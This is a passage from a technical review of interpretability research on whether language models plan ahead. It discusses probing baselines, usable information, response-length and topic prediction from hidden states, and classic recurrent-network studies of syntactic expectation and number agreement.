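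A related check is to run the same probe on an untrained model. A model with random weights has learned nothing about text, but its states still depend on the tokens it has read. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem even implies that its final state almost surely identifies the whole prompt. A probe can therefore learn from an untrained model's states that certain tokens tend to appear after "Garden". If the probe does much better on the trained model's states, training must have contributed something. That could be the prediction of "New", which an untrained model doesn't make, so this control doesn't rule out the two-step route to "York".

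### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that includes the decoder from the start. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else the encrypted version is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average loss any of them can reach:

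$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

Usable information is the reduction in that loss compared with having no input:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

If $Y$ is the token at k=2, the best predictor with no input is a table of token frequencies, so the definition of usable information has a unigram baseline built in. A hidden state can hold more usable information about $Y$ than the text it was computed from, because computation can increase usable information even though it can't increase ordinary information. Decrypting a message makes it more useful in the same way. When a linear probe finds "York" in the state at "in" but not in the raw tokens, the model's layers have done some of the computation needed to predict it.

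The subtraction matters whenever the targets differ in how predictable they are. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which error rates mislead without it. Let $X$ take one of ten nonzero values with equal probability, which gives it about 3.32 bits of entropy. Let $Y_1$ always be 0, and let $Y_2$ equal $X$ half of the time and 0 otherwise. Knowing $X$ provides no information about $Y_1$ and 1.66 bits about $Y_2$, yet a probe will predict $Y_1$ perfectly and get $Y_2$ wrong half of the time. Comparing the error rates would therefore wrongly suggest that $X$ contains more information about $Y_1$.

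Subtracting a baseline solves this, provided the score is log loss. The uncertainty about $Y_2$ is 2.66 bits without $X$ and 1 bit with $X$, when only the coin flip is left, so the difference is the correct 1.66 bits. Accuracy would not show this difference, because always guessing 0 is right half the time and a predictor with $X$ can't do better. Results on later tokens are usually accuracies, which may miss information in the same way. A state that doubles the probability of "game" from 2% to 4% gives the decoder information, but accuracy doesn't change because a comma is still the better guess.

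Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also object to usable information itself. When it is defined with squared error for numerical targets, multiplying the target by $a$ multiplies the usable information by $a^2$, even though the relationship between the variables is the same. This is a problem for probes that predict a later hidden state, because hidden states have no natural unit. It doesn't affect log loss on token identities, which can't be rescaled.

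### Predictors that read only the text

Another kind of baseline predicts the future from the same text without using the model's hidden states. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each. A separate language model marked the main events and labelled whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Linear probes predicted the labels of later events from the hidden states at the end of each event. As the baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on an independent embedding model's vectors for the story so far.

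In all four models, the hidden states predicted event types better than base rates did for at least four events ahead. They also beat both text-only predictors for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a precision score from 0 to 1, but had no reliable advantage over them for later events. Most of the apparent long-range lookahead could therefore be predicted just as well from a summary of the story.

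Since the model computes its hidden states from the text, beating a text-only baseline can't prove that they contain something the text lacks. The comparison shows which summary of the text is easier to use for prediction, and a weak text predictor makes the hidden states look good. Jung and colleagues note that they did not try stronger text predictors.

*Why2Speak* (2026) probes models for a decision about whether to intervene or stay silent, and compares the probes with a classifier that uses only weighted word counts from the prompt. Before the models wrote out any reasoning, the probes did only modestly better than the classifier, which suggests that they were mostly picking up clues in the prompt rather than a decision already made. After the reasoning, the probes did substantially better.

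Whether a probe appears to add information can depend entirely on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict which physics problems will expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11 AUROC, but it beat a predictor based on the entropy of the model's output, which measures the model's uncertainty, by only 0.03 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.14). For probes that predict later tokens, the corresponding baseline is the model's own next-token probabilities. This baseline should be standard, since the model already produces those probabilities.

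### Two studies that found little beyond the next few tokens

*Where's the Plan?* tests for lookahead in general text as a control for its work on rhyme. The researchers had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and distance to predict the token $k$ places ahead from a single hidden state. A prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all three models, and at $k=8$ it was no better than a unigram baseline at any layer. The paper concludes that hidden states do not generally contain the kind of information a plan would need.

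This is good evidence against strong, easily decodable long-range lookahead in ordinary text. Even models of this size don't seem to keep a copy of the next sentence that a probe can easily read. But the probes were weak because they had little training data for their size. A linear map from a state to the whole vocabulary has between 0.8 and 1.4 billion weights in these models, and the 1,000 training passages supplied only about 100,000 positions. *LightMTP* (2026), which probes distances up to k=20 in other models, trains on as many as 1.6 million positions per distance.

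The unigram-level accuracy at k=8 also probably reflects a limit of these probes rather than the distance at which information about the future ends. Hidden states surely contain the topic of a passage, and topic alone should allow better predictions eight tokens ahead than token frequencies do. Either the probes failed to learn this, or top-five accuracy hid it, because commas and words like "the" and "of" fill the top five places whatever the topic is. Measuring log loss would distinguish these two explanations.

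Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had even less success with probes. They trained a 24-layer model with over 300 million parameters on sequences from an artificial grammar, which it learned to complete almost perfectly. Their probes were small nonlinear networks that received the states from every layer at every position of the prefix. Probes that predicted the token at distance k were clearly better than random guessing only at k=1, and their accuracy stayed about the same at larger distances. Probes that predicted the final-layer state at the later position had similar error at every distance.

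The researchers call these results inconclusive about planning and attribute this to the size of the inputs and targets. For a prefix of 16 tokens, the probe's input contains about 390,000 numbers. They expect a more powerful probe to cause the opposite problem, since it could learn regularities of the grammar that the language model doesn't use. Their preferred measure, the mutual information between compressed versions of the states, also drops quickly with distance on this grammar. The probe may therefore have failed because the states held little information about what came later or because the probe was too weak, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

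### A test that would isolate lookahead

The obvious way to combine these controls is to subtract the baseline's score from the probe's, but this can go wrong. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a representation might contain only the information that the baseline lacks. It would then score worse than the baseline by itself, and the subtraction would give a negative number, even though the two together would do better than either. Their solution is to give the baseline $B$ to both probes and the hidden state $h_t$ to only one of them. With log loss, the difference between the probes is

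$$I_{\mathcal V}(h_t \to x_{t+k} \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(x_{t+k} \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(x_{t+k} \mid B,\, h_t)$$

In a test for "York" at k=2, $B$ should contain the true next token, "New", and a strong text-only summary of the prompt. Both probes then have "New", so a state that merely predicts "New" adds nothing. The text summary covers topic and longer phrases. The test should use all positions, not just those where the model was right, and an untrained model would show how much the probe can gain without anything the model has learned. A clear gain from $h_t$ would then be hard to explain as ordinary predictability. Neither Pal and colleagues nor *Where's the Plan?* ran such a test. *Confidence Without Cause* ran a similar one for a different question. Adding hidden states to all its other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for the gain just included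 zero.

Even a clear gain over a baseline wouldn't show that the model computed the information for later use. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To decide whether to start a new line, the model combines an estimate of the space left with features for the word it expects to write. If the word doesn't fit, the line break comes at k=1 and the word at k=2. A decoder should then be able to predict the word from the hidden state, while the line break gives a bigram baseline almost no information about it. The decoder would easily beat the baseline, even though the model needs the word for its very next prediction, the line break. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes lookahead in general to this kind of overlap between the features needed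 at different positions.

A gain would also not show that the model uses the information, because both probes only read the states. In the study of "a" and "an", the researchers intervened at the position where the model chooses the article. They altered the direction in the state that represents whether the expected word begins with a vowel sound. At the best layers, this switched the article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases. The model therefore does use information about the coming word, but the experiment measured only the choice of article at k=1. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same information again when it writes the word itself.

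## Probes for the length, topic and outcome of a whole response

In *Where's the Plan?*, linear probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than token frequencies did. General properties of a response, such as its length, topic or final answer, may be predictable much further ahead than any single token. Several groups have predicted such properties from hidden states before the model writes a word, and some conclude that models plan their responses. That conclusion depends on whether hidden states predict these properties better than the text alone, since a person who reads a question can also guess roughly how long the answer will be and what it will conclude. It also depends on whether changing the hidden state changes the response.

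### Six properties of a response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, set the problem up formally. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $H_x^\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$ from which the model goes on to produce the first response token. A rule $g$ turns the finished response into a label, for example by counting its tokens. The researchers train a probe $h_\theta$ to predict the label from the state:

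$$h_\theta(H_x^\ell) \approx g(y)$$

If the probe does clearly better than a trivial guess, they call this *response planning*. They tested six properties.

| Property | What the model had to do | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Answer a chat request | |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | |
| Choice of animal | Continue a story by introducing an animal | 25% |
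| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | 20% |
| Correctness of the answer | Analyse a hard question, then choose an option | 50% |
| Correctness of a verdict | Discuss a claim, then support it or express doubt | 50% |

The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. For four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. The correlations were weaker for the base models, which had no chat training. Probes for the other four properties beat random guessing in both kinds of model, and still did so on a second dataset for the same task. Within each model family, up to 72 billion parameters, the probes did better on larger models.

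Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better, so the probes extracted information that was missing from the models' own estimates. However, the study did not compare the probes with a predictor given only the prompt, and some answers are easy to predict from the question alone. For example, one question says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the options include "populated areas" and "the desert".

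The data also included states from partly written responses, which the researchers cut off a few tokens before the animal or the answer appeared, so the scores don't only measure what a model has computed by the end of the prompt. As a result, the probes had probably seen more training examples from the start and end of responses, which may help explain why accuracy is high at the start, falls in the middle and rises again near the end. Dong and colleagues didn't alter any states, and they leave open whether the information influences the response.

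### Early warnings and their error bounds

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, use similar probes to predict from the prompt how a response will turn out, so that a system can give a warning or skip the response. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B is asked whether osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it. It writes two sentences of explanation and then chooses the correct option. The linear probe has to predict this choice from the hidden state at the last prompt token, after layer 18 of 32.

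Since a probe will sometimes be wrong, the system should use it only when it is confident. *Conformal prediction* is a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Take $n$ validation prompts for which the model's behaviour is known, and score each one by $s_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i)$, where $\hat p(y_i)$ is the probability that the probe gave to the behaviour that occurred. For an error rate $\varepsilon$, let $\hat q$ be the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ from the bottom. With 99 prompts and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest score. For a new prompt, keep every behaviour $c$ whose score $1 - \hat p(c)$ is at most $\hat q$, and call this set $C$. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the validation prompts, then

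$$P(y \in C) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The guarantee is an average over all prompts, and an empty set counts as a miss. It doesn't mean that 90% of the warnings a system gives will be right. In their experiments, Ashok and May used a different rule that aims at this directly. They chose the lowest confidence threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{\text{correct validation predictions with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{all validation predictions with confidence} \ge \tau} \ge 0.9$$

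The proof doesn't cover this rule, so the 90% figure is better understood as a target than as a guaranteed minimum. A threshold chosen because it does well on the validation prompts tends to do slightly worse on new ones. Accuracy fell as low as 84% on one task, predicting whether a response would break a required JSON format.

The probes were most useful for predicting refusals. They made confident predictions for over 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests. They also did so for over 44% of one set of questions and over 15% of another, both of which mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90% of these predictions were right. On 27 text classification datasets, skipping the written reasoning whenever the probe made a confident prediction cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points.

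These savings don't show that the model's answer is determined early. In many of the datasets, the task is to identify the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story, which an ordinary text classifier can predict well. Ashok and May compared their probes with chance, not with such a classifier. They also didn't change any hidden states, so they didn't test whether those states affect the answer.

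Predicting whether an answer will be right is harder. Ashok and May's probes were close to random, whereas Dong and colleagues did better than chance with nonlinear probes and some partly written responses. Such probes probably detect the question's difficulty to some extent. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper points out that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its states must encode this at some point, but they need not encode whether its answer is correct.

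Probing after the response has begun may help a little more. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probes a model 48 tokens into its reasoning, using only cases where it has not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Across questions, however, at least one predictor that read only the visible text did at least as well as the hidden states.

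### Length at the first token and at the last

In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a requested number of words. Before and after this training, they used a linear probe on each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers to decode the length of its responses. At the first generated token, the probes could decode almost nothing about length from the early layers, and accuracy rose sharply around layer 10. At the last token, accuracy was already high at layer 2. Zhang and colleagues call the first result planning and the second awareness.

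Both probes predict the response's length, but only the first does so before the response is complete. The second reads the hidden state at the last token, and a state that records its position in the text already contains most of the information about the length. It makes sense that this information appears in the earliest layers, while forecasting the length takes more computation.

However, the probe may do little more than recover the length requested in the prompt. The researchers used only 100 prompts, each asking for a specific length between 128 and 512 words. If a model follows such requests at all, a state that encodes the requested number will predict the actual length. The training also reduced the average gap between requested and actual length from 31% to 11% on the benchmark that supplied the prompts. This would make the probe more accurate even if the state represented nothing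 new.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues taught models only to count the words in text they had written. This hardly improved the models' ability to write to a requested length. On a 100-point scale, Llama-3.2-3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. A model can apparently learn to measure length without using this ability when it writes.

### How much of the length a text-only predictor can guess

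Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, did include a text-only predictor. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the end of the prompt, using school-level maths problems that don't specify a response length. The table shows the average error in tokens.

| Prediction of the answer's length | Error |
|---|---|
| The same number for every problem | 58.7 |
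| Prompt length and weighted word counts | 50.5 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same problem | 34.8 |

The last row approximates the best that any predictor could do from the prompt. Even that prediction is imperfect, because the model chooses tokens partly at random and so its answers to the same problem vary in length. The linear probe closes 69% of the gap between the first row and the last, and the text features give half as much improvement as the probe.

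The other half isn't necessarily lookahead, since word counts are a crude summary of a maths problem. A hidden state could represent how many quantities the problem involves, and a probe could learn that more quantities mean a longer answer. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reports that a model's own activations predict length more accurately than separate predictors do. Scheduling software can use these predictions, but their accuracy doesn't show whether the activations encode lookahead or only properties of the prompt.

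Merzouk and colleagues also tested whether the estimate changes as the model writes. They compared a probe applied to every new state with a countdown from the estimate at the end of the prompt. The probe was more accurate by over one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often signals that it is about to correct itself. But the probe may have learned only that "Wait" precedes more text, which a predictor given only the text could also learn.

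### Pushing a response to be longer or shorter

Steering a model's hidden states along some directions can change the length of its answers. Merzouk and colleagues added their probe's direction to Llama's states at layer 24, at every position. Depending on the strength they chose, the average answer was between 155 and 283 tokens long, compared with 227 without steering. They didn't test random directions, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction.

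Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the reasoning began predicted the number of reasoning tokens, with a correlation above 0.8 in several models. The test problems came from mathematics competitions and were rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. The researchers subtracted the average state for the easiest problems from the average for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction and were longer for harder problems. Adding their average to the hidden states made the reasoning longer and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter, while the length of the final answer stayed the same.

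Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan how much to reason. But their main results include no text-only predictor, and the direction comes from differences in difficulty, which is a property of the question. So the model may represent that a problem is hard without representing how many tokens it will write.

The way steering works also allows a simpler explanation, because the direction mainly changes the score of the token that ends the reasoning. If a model has the same small probability $p$ of stopping after each token, its reasoning averages $1/p$ tokens. Lowering $p$ from 1/200 to 1/250 lengthens the average from 200 tokens to 250, even though the model never has a target length. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their own results because steering shows only that a direction can control length. They say researchers would have to patch or remove the natural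 activity along that direction to show that the model normally uses it.

### From a paragraph break to the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the content of the next paragraph from the blank-line token before it. They tested two decoders on Llama-3.2-3B. For the first, a transplant like those in Future Lens, they ran the model on only a start marker and a blank line, replaced the blank line's states at all layers with those from the original text, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. The second is a linear map from the outputs of the last 12 layers to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate program called SONAR turns into text.

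They measured how similar the result was to the real paragraph by computing the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent a passage's meaning. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the paragraph | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 |
| Transplanted state | 0.43 |
| Blank context plus the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
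| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| The model with all the earlier text | 0.82 |

One state therefore gives about as much information as the first five tokens of the paragraph, and that information is mostly about the subject. A language model graded 76% of the linear map's paragraphs as at least in a related field, but only 3% as sharing details with supporting facts. For the transplant, the figures were 43% and 15%. In one example, the real paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear map produced a paragraph about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the transplant produced a template with gaps for the date, place and field.

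The blank context is a weak baseline, because a state that recorded only the topic so far would probably beat it. Another experiment deals with this by having Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on unrelated topics. States transplanted from before the paragraph break produced text with a similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph. At the break this rose to 0.48, so the state there does not just record the preceding topic. But the breadcrumbs account would also predict this rise, because the model needs the new topic at that point to write the next paragraph's first word.

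The transplants also show that the state at the break can change what a model writes. Pochinkov and colleagues combined layers from two runs, one with a second paragraph about kidney disease and the other with a second paragraph about monster trucks. The layers about 60% to 80% of the way through the network had the most influence on the topic. But the transplanted state was the model's only source of information about the topic. In the original run, the model could also attend to the prompt, so it may not have depended on this state. The researchers leave open how far the signals they decode are causal.

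They also tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the state at the end of the prompt. The decoded outline was in at least a related field 54% of the time, and shared even minimal details with the real one only 24% of the time. For an article about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the decoded outline began with the "discovery of small-scale dinosaurs". The prompts normally gave the document's title and a rough list of topics, so someone who had read only the prompt could probably have written a better outline.

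## Tests of upcoming syntax in recurrent and early neural language models

Grammar can determine what kind of text must come later without determining the exact words. For example, a sentence that begins "As the doctor studied the textbook" still needs a main clause. Before large transformers, much of the research relevant to lookahead used such constraints to test recurrent networks, whose states are their only record of earlier text. These states often record that a clause or verb is still needed. It's less clear whether this counts as looking ahead, because a record of what is missing can consist entirely of facts about the words already read.

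### Elman's recurrent networks

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in artificial sentences such as "woman smash plate", built from a vocabulary of 29 words. The input vectors did not encode which words were alike, so the network had to learn this from word order. It could seldom predict the exact next word, because several words could usually follow, but its outputs were close to the true frequencies of the possible next words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92.

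Elman then averaged the hidden states for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, and each group split further, the verbs by whether they take an object and the nouns into kinds such as people, animals and food. The verb groups match what can come at k=1, since an object must follow "chase" and the sentence ends after "sleep".

A colleague, Tony Plate, warned that averaging could produce such groups even without learning, since words of the same category tend to follow similar words. Elman therefore repeated the analysis on all the individual states and reported the same tree. Testing an untrained network would have been a more direct check. In another test, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the network without further training. The states for "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so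 its position must come from the preceding words.

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a recurrent network on sentences that included relative clauses. The network learned these only when training began with simple sentences. Once trained this way, it gave high scores after "boys who Mary chases" to verbs that agree with "boys", even though "Mary" is closer.

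Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The hidden states for the two sentences differed along one direction throughout the relative clause, then converged along it at the main verb. A probe at "who" could therefore have predicted whether the main verb, three words later (k=3), would be singular or plural. But the probe would only be detecting the number of the first noun, which the network had already seen.

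The network also retained information it didn't need. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", nothing in the second relative clause depends on the first, but the network's states for the two clauses differed. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had found that the states of such networks encode information about the whole path through an artificial grammar. According to Elman, later work by the same group showed that some of this information played no part in the task. So even in these tiny networks, a probe could find information that had no effect on the output.

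### Surprisal and the missing main clause

For larger networks and real text, researchers borrowed a method from studies of human reading. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, used surprisal, the negative log of a word's probability, as the counterpart of reading time. They measured it in bits, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each further bit halves the probability. In this work, a network "expects" something only in the sense that it gives it a high probability.

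One test compares sentences with and without the word "As". The numbers in the last column are invented to show the predicted pattern.

| Sentence | Part measured | Example surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | Second clause | 40 |
| The doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | Second clause | 44 |
| As the doctor studied the textbook. | Ending | 7 |
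| The doctor studied the textbook. | Ending | 2 |

The first two rows measure the same words, so the difficulty of predicting "nurse" or "office" largely cancels out when they are compared. If the network has kept track of "As", the second clause should be less surprising in the first row than in the second. Here the difference is −4 bits, which makes the clause 16 times as probable. The ending should be more surprising in the third row than in the fourth, and here the difference is 5 bits. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives 9 bits, which measures how strongly "As" creates the expectation of a main clause.

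In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) ran 23 sets of this kind on four networks. Three were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks with learned gates that control what each unit stores and for how long. The fourth was a recurrent neural network grammar, which builds a parse of the sentence as part of computing each word's probability. It learned from text annotated with parses. The last column of the table comes from a different test, described below.

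| Network | Training tokens | "As" makes a second clause more likely | "As" makes an early ending less likely | Extra surprisal at "tripped" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Wikipedia | 90 million | Yes | Yes | 3.6 |
| LSTM, One Billion Word Benchmark | 800 million | Yes | No | 1.9 |
| Grammar-based network | 1 million | Yes | Yes | 2.8 |
| Small LSTM, same text as the grammar-based network | 1 million | Yes, but least | No | 0.3 |

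Futrell and colleagues conclude that a network needs either a lot of text or explicit syntax to learn that the main clause is obligatory. The last two rows support the claim about syntax, since those networks were trained on the same text and had layers of the same size. The evidence for the claim about text is weaker, because the LSTM trained on the most text showed no significant penalty for leaving out the main clause.

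The "tripped" test uses a garden-path sentence, which leads a reader towards the wrong structure. In "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", "brought" looks like the main verb until "tripped" appears. The researchers compared this sentence with an unambiguous version containing "who was brought". The Wikipedia LSTM gave "tripped" a probability about 12 times lower in the garden-path version, so its state must have encoded a definite but incorrect structure for the sentence.

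The Wikipedia LSTM's expectation of a main clause weakened as the researchers inserted longer and more complex phrases and relative clauses into the "As" clause. The grammar-based network's expectation mostly persisted, and the other two LSTMs behaved less predictably. In another garden-path test, lengthening the misleading stretch reduced the effect in the Wikipedia LSTM, whereas it increases the effect in people.

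Futrell and colleagues also had the two large LSTMs finish sentences. "The author who the editor" needs two more verb phrases, and "The manuscript that the author who the editor" needs three. Both networks usually produced two, but neither could reliably produce three. People completed the sentences needing two almost perfectly and those needing three correctly 40% to 60% of the time.

The networks were also quite poor at some rules that depend on structure. In sentences like "The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut herself", the LSTM trained on the most text treated the nearby "hairdresser" as just as relevant to "herself" as the actual subject. A Japanese LSTM learned that the word *shika* calls for a later negative verb, but when the verb in the correct clause was not negative, it then expected a negative verb in the next clause. These networks seem to have represented roughly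 that something was still to come, but not always where it belonged.

None of these experiments tests for a particular later word. The state at "textbook" can make a main clause likely without any information about "nurse" or "walked". The expectation also doesn't require preparation for distant text, because the need for a main clause already matters at k=1, where it makes a full stop unlikely. The breadcrumbs account would predict most of these results.

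### Number agreement and the units that carry it

Subject–verb agreement gives a more specific expectation. In "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", the verb has to agree with "girl" despite the plural "friends" just before it. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tested this and similar kinds of agreement in four languages. They counted an LSTM as correct if it gave the right form a higher probability than the same word with the wrong number.

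A network might succeed by learning that dogs are more likely to bark than neighbourhoods are, so the researchers also made nonsense versions of the sentences by replacing the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The table gives accuracy on these versions in per cent. The five-word LSTM processed only five words at a time, and the last row is for a model based on counts of five-word sequences.

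| Model | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Five-word LSTM | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Five-word counts | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

Native speakers of Italian scored 88.4% on the nonsense sentences, only three points above the full LSTM. But the LSTM limited to a five-word window also did well in three of the languages. The full LSTM beat it by just three points in Hebrew and Russian, about eight in Italian and 16 in English, where the test had only 41 original sentences. On average, only about four words separated the words that had to agree, so they often fit in the window together.

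Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how the English LSTM did this. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested it on sentences such as "The boy near the car smiles". Removing one unit pushed accuracy towards chance for singular subjects, and removing another did the same for plural subjects. The model still handled agreement over short distances, because other units record the number of the most recent noun or verb. Units that track sentence structure also send signals to the two number units, and seem to control when they store and release a number.

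Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, found much the same in 20 LSTMs trained on Italian from different starting weights. In 19 of them, the most important unit stored the subject's grammatical number until the verb, regardless of the nouns in between. When the subject was plural and the noun in between was singular, removing two units was enough on average to reduce accuracy to chance.

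This is better evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the network uses the information. However, the information is stored from an earlier word. In "The boy near the car smiles", the network sets the singular unit when it processes "boy". At "near", the unit still indicates that the verb at k=3 will be singular, but not that it will be "smiles".

The number of "boy" is little help in predicting the word after "near", so the network presumably learned to carry it in this unit because of the later loss at the verb. That comes close to pre-caching, although the network only stores a fact about the subject. Transformers have less need to carry the number along. Experiments that block the influence of later losses could test whether their syntax features depend on those losses.

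The network should also fail when it has to track the number of two subjects at once, because number units that are already holding one subject's number can't hold another's. In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", it has to remember the number of "son" for "avoids" and the number of "girl" for "loves". Lakretz and colleagues tested the Italian networks on sentences of this form. When the two subjects differed in number and the noun next to the inner verb was plural, the networks got the inner verb wrong more often than chance, apparently because they used the number of the outer subject. They did much better when the two dependencies came one after the other.

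The 61 Italian speakers in a parallel experiment also made more errors on the inner verb, but stayed slightly above chance. A network that had computed the forms of both verbs in advance would have no obvious reason to fail in this way. One would expect this pattern from a memory that can hold only one grammatical number at a time.

### Probes for the structure of a sentence

Surprisal shows how a network's state affects its predictions, but not how the state represents structure. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, used small nonlinear probes to predict a word's part of speech and the types of the phrases around it. The smallest phrase around "textbook", for example, is the noun phrase "the textbook", the next is the verb phrase "studied the textbook", and the third is the whole clause. With states from an LSTM language model, the best probe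 identified the type of the smallest phrase 92% of the time, compared with 82% for always guessing the most common type for each word. Larger phrases tended to be easiest to decode from deeper layers.

However, these results are not evidence for or against lookahead, because Blevins and colleagues joined the states of two language models, one reading forwards and one reading backwards. Their vector for "textbook" therefore included information from "the nurse walked into the office", which an ordinary language model would not yet have processed.

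Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, designed a probe for models that read only forwards. It treats parsing as a series of actions on a stack, a list of the parts of the sentence that still have to be joined. One action generates the next word. The other two join the top two parts of the stack, with either the later or the earlier word as the head. For "the nurse walked", a parser generates "the" and "nurse", joins them under "nurse", generates "walked", and joins "nurse" to it. After "the nurse", the phrase stays on the stack until it can be joined to a verb. The probe uses the hidden states to estimate a probability for each possible series of actions, so it can represent uncertainty about an unfinished sentence.

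More recently, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied the simplest version of this probe to Pythia-70m, a small transformer. The probe takes the states $h_1$ and $h_2$ of two words and gives each action $a$ a probability:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\big(e_a^\top\, \text{MLP}([h_1, h_2]) + b_a\big)$$

where $e_a$ and $b_a$ are learned for each action. The study measured how well the probe connected words at each layer, but used it without the rest of the parser.

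Even a perfect score would show only that the states represent how the words so far fit together. A model can represent an unfinished parse, which implies that something is missing, without having computed anything about the missing words. The probe might also learn from the words alone that "the" usually attaches to the noun after it, so it needs a control task like the one Hewitt and Liang proposed.

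### Training a network to match one that reads backwards

All the networks so far learned from ordinary text prediction, so any information their states held about later words was a by-product. *Twin Networks* (2017) describes a way to train a network directly to hold this information. A second recurrent network reads the same sequence in reverse and predicts each word from the words after it. Training also pushes the forward network's state toward the backward network's state for the same word.

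Suppose the forward network has read up to "textbook" and the next word is at k=1. The backward state it has to match comes only from the words at k=2 and beyond. The forward network hasn't read those words, so it can match only what is predictable about them. If the penalty is the squared distance, the best forward state is an average of the backward states for all the ways the text might continue. That average would be more informative when the continuations have more in common.

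The backward network shapes the forward states during training, but it can't be used to generate text because it needs words that don't exist yet. Later methods that train models to predict several tokens use the tokens themselves as targets. Success with either approach would show that a network can learn to represent more of the future when training rewards it, but not how much it represents after ordinary next-word training.

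## Training runs that remove the incentive to prepare for later tokens

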